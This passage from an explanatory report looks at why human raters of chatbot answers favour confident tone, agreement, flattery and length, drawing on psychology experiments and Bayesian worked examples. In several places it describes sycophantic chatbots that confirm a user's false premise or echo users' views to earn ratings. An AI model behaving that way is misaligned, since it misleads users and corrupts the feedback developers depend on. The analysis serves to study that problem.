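To test whether confidence persuades by itself, researchers have to vary it while holding accuracy fixed. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, did this in three experiments with college students, who read two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the chance that each of a series of stocks would rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. According to a Wake Forest University press release issued before the paper was published, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), there were 24 stocks and both advisers were right about the same number. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

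In the choice model, a two-to-one split between equally accurate advisers gives a b of about 0.69, more than twice the 0.3 in the earlier examples. The value would probably have been smaller if the advisers had differed less in confidence.

An investor who believed the extreme adviser's stated confidence could lose money. Suppose both advisers are right about 16 of the 24 stocks, or 67%, but the moderate adviser states 67% confidence in each forecast and the extreme adviser states 95%. An investor who believed the 95% figure would think it worth risking £10 to win £1 on each forecast, but at the true rate of 67%, that bet loses about £2.67 on average.

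The students' preference for the extreme adviser was a bias and not just a taste for decisiveness. Price and Stone found that confidence raised the students' estimates of how much an adviser knew and, in the third experiment, of how many forecasts the adviser had got right. Students who thought an adviser had known more or been right more often were also more likely to prefer that adviser.

Accuracy may also explain part of the effect. When a stock rose, a forecast of 95% was closer to the outcome than a forecast of 67%, and the students may have given the extreme adviser credit for that. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) avoided this problem by having people estimate a quantity, so that an adviser's closeness to the answer did not depend on how confident the adviser was.

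### When listeners learn who was right

Confidence can make speakers less credible if they turn out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this with imaginary court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In the first experiment, as Jarrett (2007) describes it in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The witness was either certain or unsure, and either did or did not make a mistake about when a thief left a room. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when neither made a mistake, but less credible when both did.

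In a second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident and an unconfident witness. They initially believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible. The mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, but participants apparently used them to judge how reliable each witness's confidence was in general.

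MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney proposed in 2008 that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they see evidence to the contrary. On this view, listeners treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, and stop relying on it once they can compare it with the speaker's record.

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) compare confidence to a promise in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*. A confident speaker invites others to rely on a claim and accepts a loss of reputation if it proves false. This would explain why confidence is sometimes credible, since a car dealer who expects to see the buyer again has something to lose by exaggerating. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser and were more likely to follow the confident one. After they learned that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident adviser more than the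 confident one. In two of the experiments, advisers whom people had followed for their confidence also lost more trust after bad advice than advisers whom people had followed for their competence.

Listeners also care whether a speaker had good reason to be confident. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) found in *Speaker trustworthiness* that strong evidence restored trust in confident speakers who were wrong, and that weak evidence damaged trust in confident speakers who were right. In one of their examples, a witness confidently identifies the wrong person because that person has an identical twin. In another, a witness who never saw the face picks the right person by luck. A witness's explanation can also matter. Dodson and Dobolyi (2017) found in *Judging guilt and accuracy* that people discounted highly confident eyewitnesses who justified an identification by pointing to a particular facial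 feature.

All these corrections depend on information that listeners often lack. Sah and colleagues tested what happens without it. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of five strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Better estimates improved their chances of winning $100. For each photograph, an adviser gave a ten-pound range and said how confident they were in it. Each adviser expressed either high or low confidence, and was either right all five times or wrong all five times. Participants could then revise their estimates. Some learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never did, and some could pay to find out.

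The researchers measured influence by how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's. A score of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means the participant adopted it completely.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |

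When information was free, the difference between confident and unconfident advisers could have been due to chance. Accuracy mattered much more, with accurate advisers scoring 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Participants also rated confident advisers who were wrong as the least credible. Without information, participants could not tell good advisers from bad ones, and they followed the confident ones almost completely. The published test statistics imply a d of roughly 0.5 for this difference, a medium effect by Cohen's benchmarks.

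People were more cautious in rating confident advisers than in following their advice. Those who had no information about accuracy gave confident, accurate advisers an average credibility rating of 3.5 out of 5, while those who could see that such advisers were right gave them 4.4. But both groups shifted their answers towards the advice by about the same amount. A developer who looked only at the ratings could therefore underestimate how much a confident answer affects what people do.

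Some participants could buy information for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect estimate earned only two tickets, so many had good reason not to buy. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The adviser's actual accuracy made no difference to how often they bought it. Confident advisers were therefore more persuasive and also less likely to have their errors discovered. Among people who never bought information, confident advisers had about twice the influence of unconfident ones, while among those who did, the difference disappeared. Participants chose whether to buy, so these two groups may have differed in other ways too.

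### Uncertain advice and hesitant advisers

An adviser can express uncertainty without sounding unsure. "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" suggests that the speaker may not know much about the weather. "There is a 70% chance of rain" describes an uncertain event, and a good forecaster could say it confidently. Researchers who compare a confident adviser with a hesitant one may therefore be measuring people's dislike of hesitation rather than of uncertainty.

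Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated advisers' confidence from the certainty of their advice in 11 studies published in 2018. Participants received advice about uncertain events, such as the results of sports games, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. As in earlier research, they thought less of advisers who said they were not sure. But they did not penalise advisers who gave a range, stated a numerical probability or called one outcome more likely than another. When participants chose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that people don't inherently dislike uncertain advice.

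This result and Price and Stone's seem to conflict because the two studies made different comparisons. Price and Stone compared an adviser who gave moderate probabilities with one who gave extreme ones, and people preferred the extreme adviser. Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared probabilities with flat predictions. People may accept that an honest forecast includes a number below 100% and still think that a forecaster who says 95% knows more than one who says 67%.

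Doubt can make an expert more persuasive. In experiments published in 2010, Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala had people read messages from sources who differed in expertise and in how certain they sounded. Experts were more persuasive when they expressed some uncertainty, and non-experts when they expressed certainty. Karmarkar and Tormala's explanation was that people expect experts to be sure and amateurs to be unsure, so they pay closer attention when a source surprises them. If they are right, doubt helps an expert only when the message is good enough to benefit from that attention.

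Two other studies suggest that an adviser can sound too sure. In *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), expert witnesses were most credible when they showed moderate confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This preference disappeared when the situation seemed highly certain, which would make sense if reflective people consider how much confidence a question allows.

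This fits less well with Price and Stone's third experiment, in which students who enjoyed thinking were, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident adviser. People can enjoy thinking without stopping to question a first impression, which may explain some of the difference.

Palmeira and Heath also found that when an adviser makes several predictions, people take variation in confidence as a sign of expertise. An adviser who is very sure of some predictions and unsure of others can seem more expert than one who is equally confident in all of them, even if the first is less confident on average. This fits the calibration account, since uniform confidence doesn't help listeners decide which claims to trust.

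The short answer to the Denver user could therefore be firmer without being falsely precise. It includes an unnecessary "probably" in the statement that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, which is well established. A better version would state that fact plainly and express uncertainty only about the cooking time, perhaps by suggesting one to three extra minutes and a taste before draining. The research on advisers gives some reason to expect that people would accept this kind of uncertainty, but those advisers were human, and raters might react differently when hedged or assertive answers come from an AI.

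### Confidence in an ordinary rating task

A typical rating task has most of the features that favour the confidence heuristic. Annotators often don't know which model wrote an answer, and Arena's voters see two anonymous answers, so they have no track record to correct the presumption that a confident source is well calibrated. Most also never learn whether the answer they chose was right. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, participants who received no such information followed confident advisers almost completely.

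Raters can often look up the facts, but this takes time, so their situation is closest to that of the participants who had to pay. If raters behave the same way, they will check confident answers less often than hesitant ones, even though a confident mistake is more likely to mislead someone.

Experience would not necessarily teach raters how well a confident tone predicts accuracy. Gruning and Krueger, in the *Journal of Expertise*, distinguish settings with good feedback, where confidence goes with accuracy, from "wicked" environments, where feedback is noisy, late or hard to obtain and confidence does not indicate accuracy. An annotator who has judged a thousand answers without learning which were correct has had no chance to learn when to trust a confident tone.

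Concern for reputation also restrains an AI model less than a human speaker. An anonymous model has no reputation to lose with a rater who won't recognize it later. Its interests, if it has any, may not match the rater's either. Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not the advice is good. A chatbot trained on ratings is in a similar position.

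Some features of the rating task work against the heuristic. A rater who sees two conflicting answers on one screen can tell that at least one is wrong, which would not be apparent from a single confident answer. A rater may also notice a mistake in one part of an answer, and the experiments with witnesses suggest that one confident error can reduce trust in everything else the source says. But the rater has to notice the error first, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more factual errors when the text was assertive.

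Users who rate answers to their own questions have a better chance of finding out the truth, but often only after they have submitted the rating. A user in Denver who shortens the cooking time for pasta on a chatbot's confident but wrong advice will find it undercooked, and may then trust that chatbot less than one that had sounded unsure. By then the developer may already have recorded a thumbs-up for the wrong answer.

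## Why do people favour agreement and praise?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The term covers several processes. The Denver user, who believes that water boils at a higher temperature at altitude, might search only for pages that say so, or check every line of the answer that contradicts them and skim the one that agrees. They might also infer that a chatbot is reliable on physics because it gave the answer they think is correct. People can also favour agreement for reasons that have little to do with evidence, and the user might just like being told they are right.

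Each of these would favour the flattering answer, so a developer can't tell from the user's vote alone which one influenced it. The remedies differ, though. Showing the user a table of boiling points would correct the inference about the chatbot's knowledge, but might not affect the pleasure of being praised.

### Choosing what to read

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people who have committed to a view look for support and neglect challenges, because holding conflicting thoughts is unpleasant. Researchers usually test this by having participants state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles, half of which support that opinion or decision. In a 1961 study, mothers said whether they thought genes or environment had more influence on a child's development, then chose between speeches for the two sides. Most wanted to hear the speech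 for their own side.

Later experiments were less consistent, and a 1965 review found that the results contradicted Festinger about as often as they supported him. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants and found a moderate preference for supporting information (d = 0.36), with no sign that missing studies had inflated it. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* converts this figure to 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one, a split of about 66 to 34. On the log-odds scale of the choice model, that is about 0.65, roughly twice the weight of 0.3 in the pasta example.

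Results for individual groups varied widely around the average, from below −1, a strong preference for opposing information, to above 3. Hart and colleagues traced some of this variation to the conditions of each study.

| Condition | Preference for supporting information (d) |
|---|---|
| Issue touches on personal values | 0.51 |
| Issue does not touch on personal values | 0.24 |
| Low confidence in one's own view | 0.45 |
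| High confidence in one's own view | 0.23 |
| Supporting information comes from novices or peers | 0.00 |
| Supporting information is more useful for the task | 0.54 |
| Opposing information is more useful for the task | −0.39 |

People with little confidence in their views preferred supporting information more strongly than confident people did, which suggests that they were partly protecting those views from challenge. But the preference reversed when opposing information was more useful. In one experiment from 1964, confident participants who expected to debate an issue wanted to read the other side's arguments, while those who expected to present their own opinion wanted supporting ones. The evidence for this reversal comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis, but it fits the idea that people want to be right as well as feel that they are, and that the task affects which matters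 more.

A rater shown two answers doesn't choose what to read, so selective search probably has little direct effect on a single comparison. It could have more effect when users choose which chatbot to open, or when raters who look things up choose which claims to check and which search results to click.

Users also choose how to phrase a question. Hart and colleagues excluded studies of a related habit, positive hypothesis testing, in which people ask questions that would get a "yes" if their hunch were right. For example, to find out whether a stranger is an extravert, someone might ask whether they enjoy parties. The question is still a fair test because the stranger can say no. A user who asks a chatbot why water boils at a higher temperature at altitude is doing something similar. The question does little harm if the chatbot corrects the false premise, but a sycophantic chatbot would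 give reasons for it.

### Scrutiny of opposing evidence

In a 1979 experiment on how people judge opposing evidence, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a preference for one method could not explain the results. Students rated how well each study had been done and how convincing it was, both on scales from −8 to 8.

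Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points higher for quality than the other study, and 3.2 points higher for persuasiveness. Opponents rated it 1.8 and 2.2 points lower. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, repeated the experiment online with 118 people. The gaps were 3.2 and 4.1 points among supporters and 2.8 and 2.2 points among opponents, so the result replicated well 35 years later and outside a university. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found a substantial bias of this kind in four studies using essays on two controversial issues.

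Lord, Ross and Lepper's second conclusion, that mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart, has less support from later research. After reading the same two studies, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. But these figures were the students' own estimates of how much they had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead measured attitudes before and after the reading has found such polarization. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that it does happen, but infrequently.

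The original experiment also had no comparison group, because every student read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly varied how many studies on each side people read. After adjusting for people's earlier views and backgrounds, each study that found no deterrent effect lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about 0.5 on a seven-point scale, and each study that found a deterrent effect raised liberals' belief by about 0.3. Both groups moved towards evidence that most of them would have found unwelcome.

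People can therefore rate opposing evidence poorly and still learn from it. This is reassuring for public debate but less so for preference data, which contain only the rating. If an annotator marks an answer down for contradicting them and accepts its point an hour later, the reward model is still trained on the low mark.

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) examines how people come to rate opposing arguments lower. In two experiments, participants spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, thought of more objections to them and judged them weaker. This process is separate from selective search, because participants read arguments on both sides but examined the conflicting ones more closely.

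It makes sense to check surprising claims more carefully, but doing so unequally distorts a comparison between two answers. Suppose each answer contains one mistake, and a rater finds 60% of the mistakes in answers that contradict their views and 30% in answers that agree with them. The rater will find a mistake only in the contradicting answer 42% of the time, and only in the agreeing answer 12% of the time. If they choose the answer that seems free of mistakes, and choose at random when they find both mistakes or neither, they will choose the agreeing answer about 65% of the time. A developer who reviewed the rater's comments would find nothing wrong with them, because every reported mistake was real.

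### Agreement as a sign of a reliable source

Even a person who cares only about the truth can have good reason to trust a source that agrees with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) built a model of the news market on this idea in *Media Bias and Reputation*. In the model, readers who don't know how good a newspaper is think better of it when its reports match what they already expected. Newspapers can therefore build a reputation for quality by slanting reports towards their readers' beliefs, even though the slant can leave everyone in the market worse off.

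The inference is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Suppose a rater thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and asks a source about it. The source is equally likely to be reliable, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or uninformed, in which case it is right 50% of the time. A reliable source agrees with the rater if the claim is true and the source gets it right, or if the claim is false and the source gets it wrong:

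P(agrees | reliable) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

An uninformed source agrees half the time whatever the truth is. Because the two types are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a source is reliable is then

P(reliable | agrees) = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60

P(reliable | disagrees) = 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 0.34

Agreement raises the rater's trust in the source from 50% to about 60%, and disagreement lowers it to about 34%. The rater has made no error in reasoning, but if the rater's belief is false, a reliable source will probably disagree and lose the rater's trust. For example, the short pasta answer would lose the trust of a user who was 80% sure that water boils at a higher temperature in Denver.

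The effect grows with the rater's confidence. A rater who gives the claim a probability of 50% learns nothing about the source's reliability from its answer. A rater who gives it 95% would judge the source about 63% likely to be reliable if it agrees and about 22% likely if it disagrees.

This reasoning assumes that sources try to report the truth. Suppose a third type of source, an echo, always repeats the rater's view, and all three types are equally likely beforehand.

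| Type of source | Before the answer | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Uninformed | 33% | 22% | 66% |
| Echo | 33% | 45% | 0% |

Agreement now makes an uninformed source less likely and an echo more likely by about the same amount, so the probability that the source is reliable stays at about 33%. Disagreement is now slightly better evidence of reliability than agreement, because an echo never disagrees.

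Agreement therefore misleads a rater who doesn't consider that the source might be an echo, and the error grows with each further agreement. Suppose the source agrees with the rater on five unrelated claims, each of which the rater thinks 80% likely. A rater who assumes the source is either reliable or uninformed would be about 88% sure that it is reliable. A rater who also considers that it might be an echo would think it 80% likely to be one and 18% likely to be reliable. After months of agreement from a chatbot, a user could reach either conclusion, depending on whether they consider that it might be an echo.

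Agreement also makes the rater more confident in the claim itself. If the rater considers only reliable and uninformed sources, their confidence rises from 80% to about 90%. If they also allow for a source that echoes their view, it rises only to about 86%, because some of the agreement would have happened whether or not the claim was true.

Independent evidence can change this judgment. If the rater looks up the claim and finds that it is false, the probability that the agreeing source is reliable drops to about 6%, while that of a disagreeing source rises to about 64%. For this reason, Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant where readers receive independent evidence about what happened. Finding that the claim was true would help much less, because the agreeing source would still be slightly more likely to be an echo (42%) than reliable (38%). Users who want to know whether a chatbot is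 an echo therefore learn most from cases where they were wrong.

### Wishes and starting beliefs

Many psychologists attribute the capital punishment results to motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they would like to be true. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's account, someone who already thinks the death penalty deters murder can reasonably suspect that a study finding otherwise is flawed, even if they have no wish for deterrence to be real. A physics teacher would likewise doubt a pupil's thermometer before doubting the boiling point of water.

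Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments often cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers randomly give people evidence that supports or challenges their political side and compare how they rate it, but they can't randomly assign the political side itself. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment, for example, differ both in what they would like to be true and in what they already believe, perhaps because they have read different things. Either difference could produce a gap between their ratings.

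The worked example shows that prior beliefs alone can make a rater favour agreement. Suppose the rater who is 80% sure of a claim hears from one source that agrees and one that disagrees, each equally likely at first to be reliable or uninformed. Their evidence cancels out, so the rater stays 80% sure, but now thinks the agreeing source is 55% likely to be reliable and the disagreeing one only 26% likely. The replications of the capital punishment experiment also found better ratings for agreeable evidence and no polarization when they measured attitudes directly. This doesn't prove that participants reasoned like Bayesians, but it does show that their ratings are weak evidence of wishful thinking.

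Some results on selective search seem to fit a need for reassurance better than a search for the most reliable source. If people chose sources only for their likely reliability, those who were surest of their views should have had the strongest preference for agreement. Hart and colleagues found that they had a weaker preference than less confident people. The comparison is imperfect, since the studies measured confidence in several ways, including mood, anxiety and false feedback about a person's ability. Very confident people may also have a weaker preference because they expect to learn little from either side.

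A cleaner experiment would leave people's starting beliefs alone and vary how much they want to be right, for example by paying a randomly chosen half of the raters for each accurate judgment. If payment reduced the preference for answers that agree with the rater, a desire for agreement would be part of the cause. Raters who simply held false beliefs would improve only if payment led them to look things up, so the experiment should also record whether they did.

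What a developer should do depends on why a rater prefers the flattering pasta answer. If the reason is a false belief about boiling points, the rater should change their vote after seeing the evidence, and the developer could avoid the error by choosing raters who know the subject or giving everyone a reliable reference. A rater who wants the user to have been right may instead look for a reason to keep the original vote.

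### Liking those who agree and praise

People also favour agreement because they like those who agree with them. Psychologists use the term ingratiation for deliberate attempts to be liked. *Ingratiation as a political tactic*, a paper on office politics, lists agreeing with someone as one of four common tactics, along with praising them, doing them favours and presenting oneself well. An employee who always agrees with the boss is therefore doing something similar to one who compliments the boss's judgment.

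Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined earlier studies and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. The size of the effects depended on the tactic and how transparent it was. If the same holds for chatbots, the wording of the rating question matters. A rater asked which answer is more accurate is making something like a performance evaluation. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify what to judge, which leaves more room for liking to influence the rating.

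In 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) reported experiments in which obvious flattery partly succeeded, although Gordon's finding on transparency might suggest that it fails. Participants read a leaflet in which a department store complimented their fashion sense. According to Scientific American, they overwhelmingly recognised that the store had a reason to flatter them. Some had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others had no time limit. According to HKUST (2010), people who answered quickly gave far more positive ratings, even for the store's sincerity.

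In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose straight after reading, 54% picked the flattering store, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later. Chan and Sengupta proposed that flattery produces an automatic favourable reaction, which people correct when they stop to think about the motive. The correction becomes harder to recall after a few days, but the favourable reaction remains. In a third experiment, bad news about the store, such as high prices, damaged people's considered opinions of it but not their automatic ones.

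Flattery lost its effect on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities. This suggests that people respond to flattery because they want to think well of themselves, and respond less when something else has just satisfied that wish. A Bayesian account of trust can't easily explain this result, because writing about oneself shouldn't change what a leaflet reveals about a shop. The experiments were small, though. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* describes one with 55 students, so the exact percentages may be imprecise.

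Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke studied how shoppers react to flattery from shop assistants, and Dahl told UBC News that consumers automatically mistrust it. Chan and Sengupta's participants, by contrast, reacted warmly at first and became suspicious on reflection. Perhaps people have learned to be wary of salespeople they meet in person but not of leaflets. If so, users' automatic reaction to a chatbot's praise may depend on whether they think it is trying to sell them something.

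A rater who has several minutes and a list of criteria can discount an obvious compliment. A user who clicks a thumbs-up in a second is more like the participants who had to answer quickly. A user who decides a few days later which chatbot to open is more like those who chose their coupon after a delay. A developer who relies on careful ratings could therefore see little benefit from flattery, even while users keep returning to the chatbot that flatters them.

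### Praise from a computer

Praise can influence people even when it comes from a computer. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received sincere praise, insincere praise or generic feedback from it. Those who received insincere praise felt better, thought they had done better and rated the computer more highly than those who received generic feedback. Insincere praise had much the same effect as sincere praise.

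The experiment was too small to show that sincerity makes no difference. With about 14 people in each group, a difference between two groups would only be statistically significant with a d of nearly 0.8, a large effect by Cohen's benchmarks. Sincere praise could have had a noticeably stronger effect that went undetected. The difference between praise and generic feedback is better supported, because it was large enough to detect even in such small groups.

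People don't treat computers exactly as they treat other people. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a text conversation with a computer program, but told some of them that their partner was a person in another room. Those who believed this did much more to build a relationship with their partner. This limits how far the research on human flatterers applies to machines, but it doesn't contradict Fogg and Nass, because a person can enjoy a compliment without wanting a relationship with its source. Both experiments also predate chatbots that can discuss a user's own work or marriage, like those Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

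### Watching someone else receive praise

In all these experiments, the person who judged the flatterer had also been flattered, but a paid annotator usually reads praise addressed to someone else. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta examined how people react when they see another person receive a compliment that seems sincere. Observers' attitudes were positive when they thought about it, but they also spontaneously compared themselves with the recipient, which produced a negative reaction. NTU Singapore (2017) attributes that reaction to envy and to frustration at not having received a similar compliment, and reports that it led observers to dislike, at an automatic level, both the salesperson who gave the compliment and the customer who received it.

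An annotator has less reason than a fellow shopper to envy a stranger who asked about pasta, so the negative reaction may be weak or absent. But even then, the annotator does not feel the user's pleasure at the compliment. Praise should therefore raise ratings more when users rate answers to their own questions than when third parties rate them.

If people favour agreement because it matches what they already believe, it should produce a smaller difference between users' and annotators' ratings than praise does, since some annotators share the user's mistake. A developer could test this by recording what each rater believes about the claim, then having users and annotators rate four versions of the same answer, with and without agreement and with and without praise. The annotators who share the user's belief would be the most informative group, because they would have the same reason to trust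 the agreeing answer but the praise would not be directed at them.

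## Why can a longer answer seem better?

The wrong pasta answer is also much longer than the correct one, at four paragraphs and a table compared with two sentences. This may help it. Voters on Arena and its French counterpart Compar:IA choose longer answers somewhat more often, even after adjustment for each model's average strength. The reason is not obvious, since processing fluency should favour the shorter answer.

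A preference for easy reading can coexist with a preference for longer answers, because a text can be long without being difficult. Each sentence of a long answer can be easy, and the whole may be easier to follow than a short answer that skips a step. But this only explains why length might do an answer little harm, not why it would make the answer seem better.

When people have to supply the content themselves, a larger number of examples can be more convincing, but the difficulty of thinking of them can have the opposite effect. In a study that von Helversen et al. (2008) describe, people who recalled 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six, presumably because 12 were hard to find. Someone who reads 12 reasons from a chatbot doesn't have to think of them, so the number can impress them without that difficulty counting against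 it.

### Counting arguments

Raters may treat a long answer as one that makes many points. In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested whether more arguments persuade people regardless of the arguments' quality. Students read a message in favour of a new graduation exam. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the study, some students were told the exam would start the next year, and others in ten years, when it would hardly concern them. The message contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. The students then rated the proposal on nine-point scales such as good to bad.

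Catapano explains in *15 reasons you should read this article!* that students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with more at stake found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three weak ones.

Petty and Cacioppo explain this with the elaboration likelihood model. People who lack the motivation or the ability to examine arguments rely more on simple cues, such as the length of a list. An advertisement with 20 reasons to buy a brand of cigarettes might briefly impress teenagers who don't smoke, just because there are so many. An annotator who badly wants to judge a tax question correctly but knows no tax law has the motivation without the ability, and may also have to rely on cues. Petty and Cacioppo expect opinions based on cues to fade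 sooner than opinions based on arguments, but a vote for the longer answer stays in the preference data even if the rater's good opinion of it fades.

In other experiments, more arguments did not always persuade people more. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people a message with two or six arguments. Six arguments were more persuasive than two to people who expected to discuss the topic later, but the number made no difference to people who expected to discuss something else. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* again compared three arguments with nine, this time of moderate quality, and found no significant overall effect of number.

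The results of the studies by Chaiken and by Petty and Cacioppo differ mainly for people with little at stake. Chaiken's uninterested readers were more persuaded by a likeable writer, so perhaps this easier cue meant they didn't need to count arguments. Raters comparing two anonymous answers on a screen have fewer other cues, and they can see which answer is longer before reading either.

More arguments also give the reader more information to base a judgment on. *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness* (2025) distinguishes this benefit from the simple rule that more arguments are better. The two effects are hard to separate in an experiment that adds real arguments, at least when the arguments are good.

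### Effort and knowledge

Length might also suggest that someone worked hard on an answer. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues asked people to judge a poem that had supposedly taken either four or 18 hours to write. According to Big Think, people who believed it had taken 18 hours rated it more highly and thought it was worth more money. The researchers got the same result with a painting.

Kruger and colleagues' findings are weak support for an effect of length, because participants were told how long the work had taken and didn't have to infer effort from the number of words. It is also easy to disrupt people's tendency to infer quality from effort. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent, and whether they inferred quality from effort depended on which idea they were given.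 A rater who remembers that a chatbot can write four paragraphs in seconds has little reason to give it credit for hard work, though habits learned from reading human writers may persist.

A more plausible explanation is that raters take length as a sign of knowledge. Suppose people who know a subject write a full page in reply to 60% of questions, while people who are guessing do so for 20%. A full page then triples the odds that the writer knows the subject. But if a chatbot writes a full page equally often whether or not it knows the answer, the length of its answer doesn't change the odds that it knows. A rater who still treats length as a sign of knowledge will overrate the chatbot's long answers.

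Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala found that readers infer expertise from the number of arguments, but also become suspicious. In their first experiment, 369 people saw a social media post that gave three or nine reasons to try a brand of cold-brew coffee. The nine-reason version made the writer seem both more expert and more biased. People's attitudes to the coffee were only slightly better, and they were no keener to try it. In a later experiment, 969 people read between one and ten positive reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. Most expected a reviewer to leave just one, and two were enough to make the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), by a group that includes the same three researchers, also reports that giving many arguments makes people seem both more expert and more intent on persuading.

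Catapano suggests that people become suspicious when a message exceeds what is normal for its setting. Long answers are normal for chatbots, and a chatbot explaining how to cook pasta isn't obviously selling anything. Raters may therefore see a long answer as a sign of expertise, without the suspicion that cancelled this benefit in the coffee and restaurant experiments. This is a guess, because nobody in those experiments judged a chatbot.

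### Separating length from content

To test whether length itself persuades, researchers have to add words without adding substance. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) gave 120 students an invented interview with a biology student who argued against preserving the environment. Every version contained three arguments, but the wordy arguments averaged about 160 words and the concise ones about 70 to 80. In a pretest, readers found the wordy and concise arguments similarly strong and easy to understand.

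The students had earlier listed facts they knew about preservation and things they had done about it. Among the third who listed least, those who read the wordy version ended up about 1.5 points closer to the speaker's view on a 15-point scale than those who read the concise one. Among the third who listed most, the gap was about 0.1 points. The predicted interaction was not statistically significant, though, and each combination of conditions had only 8 to 14 students.

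The experiment also does little to explain how length persuaded people. On average, students rated the speaker as somewhat more expert in the wordy version, but the least informed third, who were the ones persuaded, gave almost identical expertise ratings for both versions. Length also had no significant effect on how valid students found the arguments.

*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested whether length could explain an earlier finding. People had liked explanations of psychological findings better if they mentioned the brain, even when the neuroscience was irrelevant, but those explanations were also longer. Weisberg and colleagues therefore made a long and a short version of each kind of explanation. They trimmed the ones with neuroscience and padded the ones without it, using psychological wording that added nothing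 to the explanation.

They report recruiting 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers, but the abstract gives a total of 322. Each participant read descriptions of four findings, such as that babies can do simple arithmetic, and rated one explanation of each from −3 (very unsatisfying) to 3 (very satisfying). Some explanations were good, and others merely restated the finding.

| Feature of the explanation | Average rating with it | Average rating without it |
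|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant neuroscience | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| A real explanation, not a restatement | 0.58 | −0.13 |

Length and neuroscience independently raised ratings. The effect of length corresponds to a d of about 0.12, which means that a randomly chosen rating of a long explanation would be higher than one of a short explanation about 53% of the time. The difference between good and bad explanations was about three times as large, so participants responded to quality as well as length.

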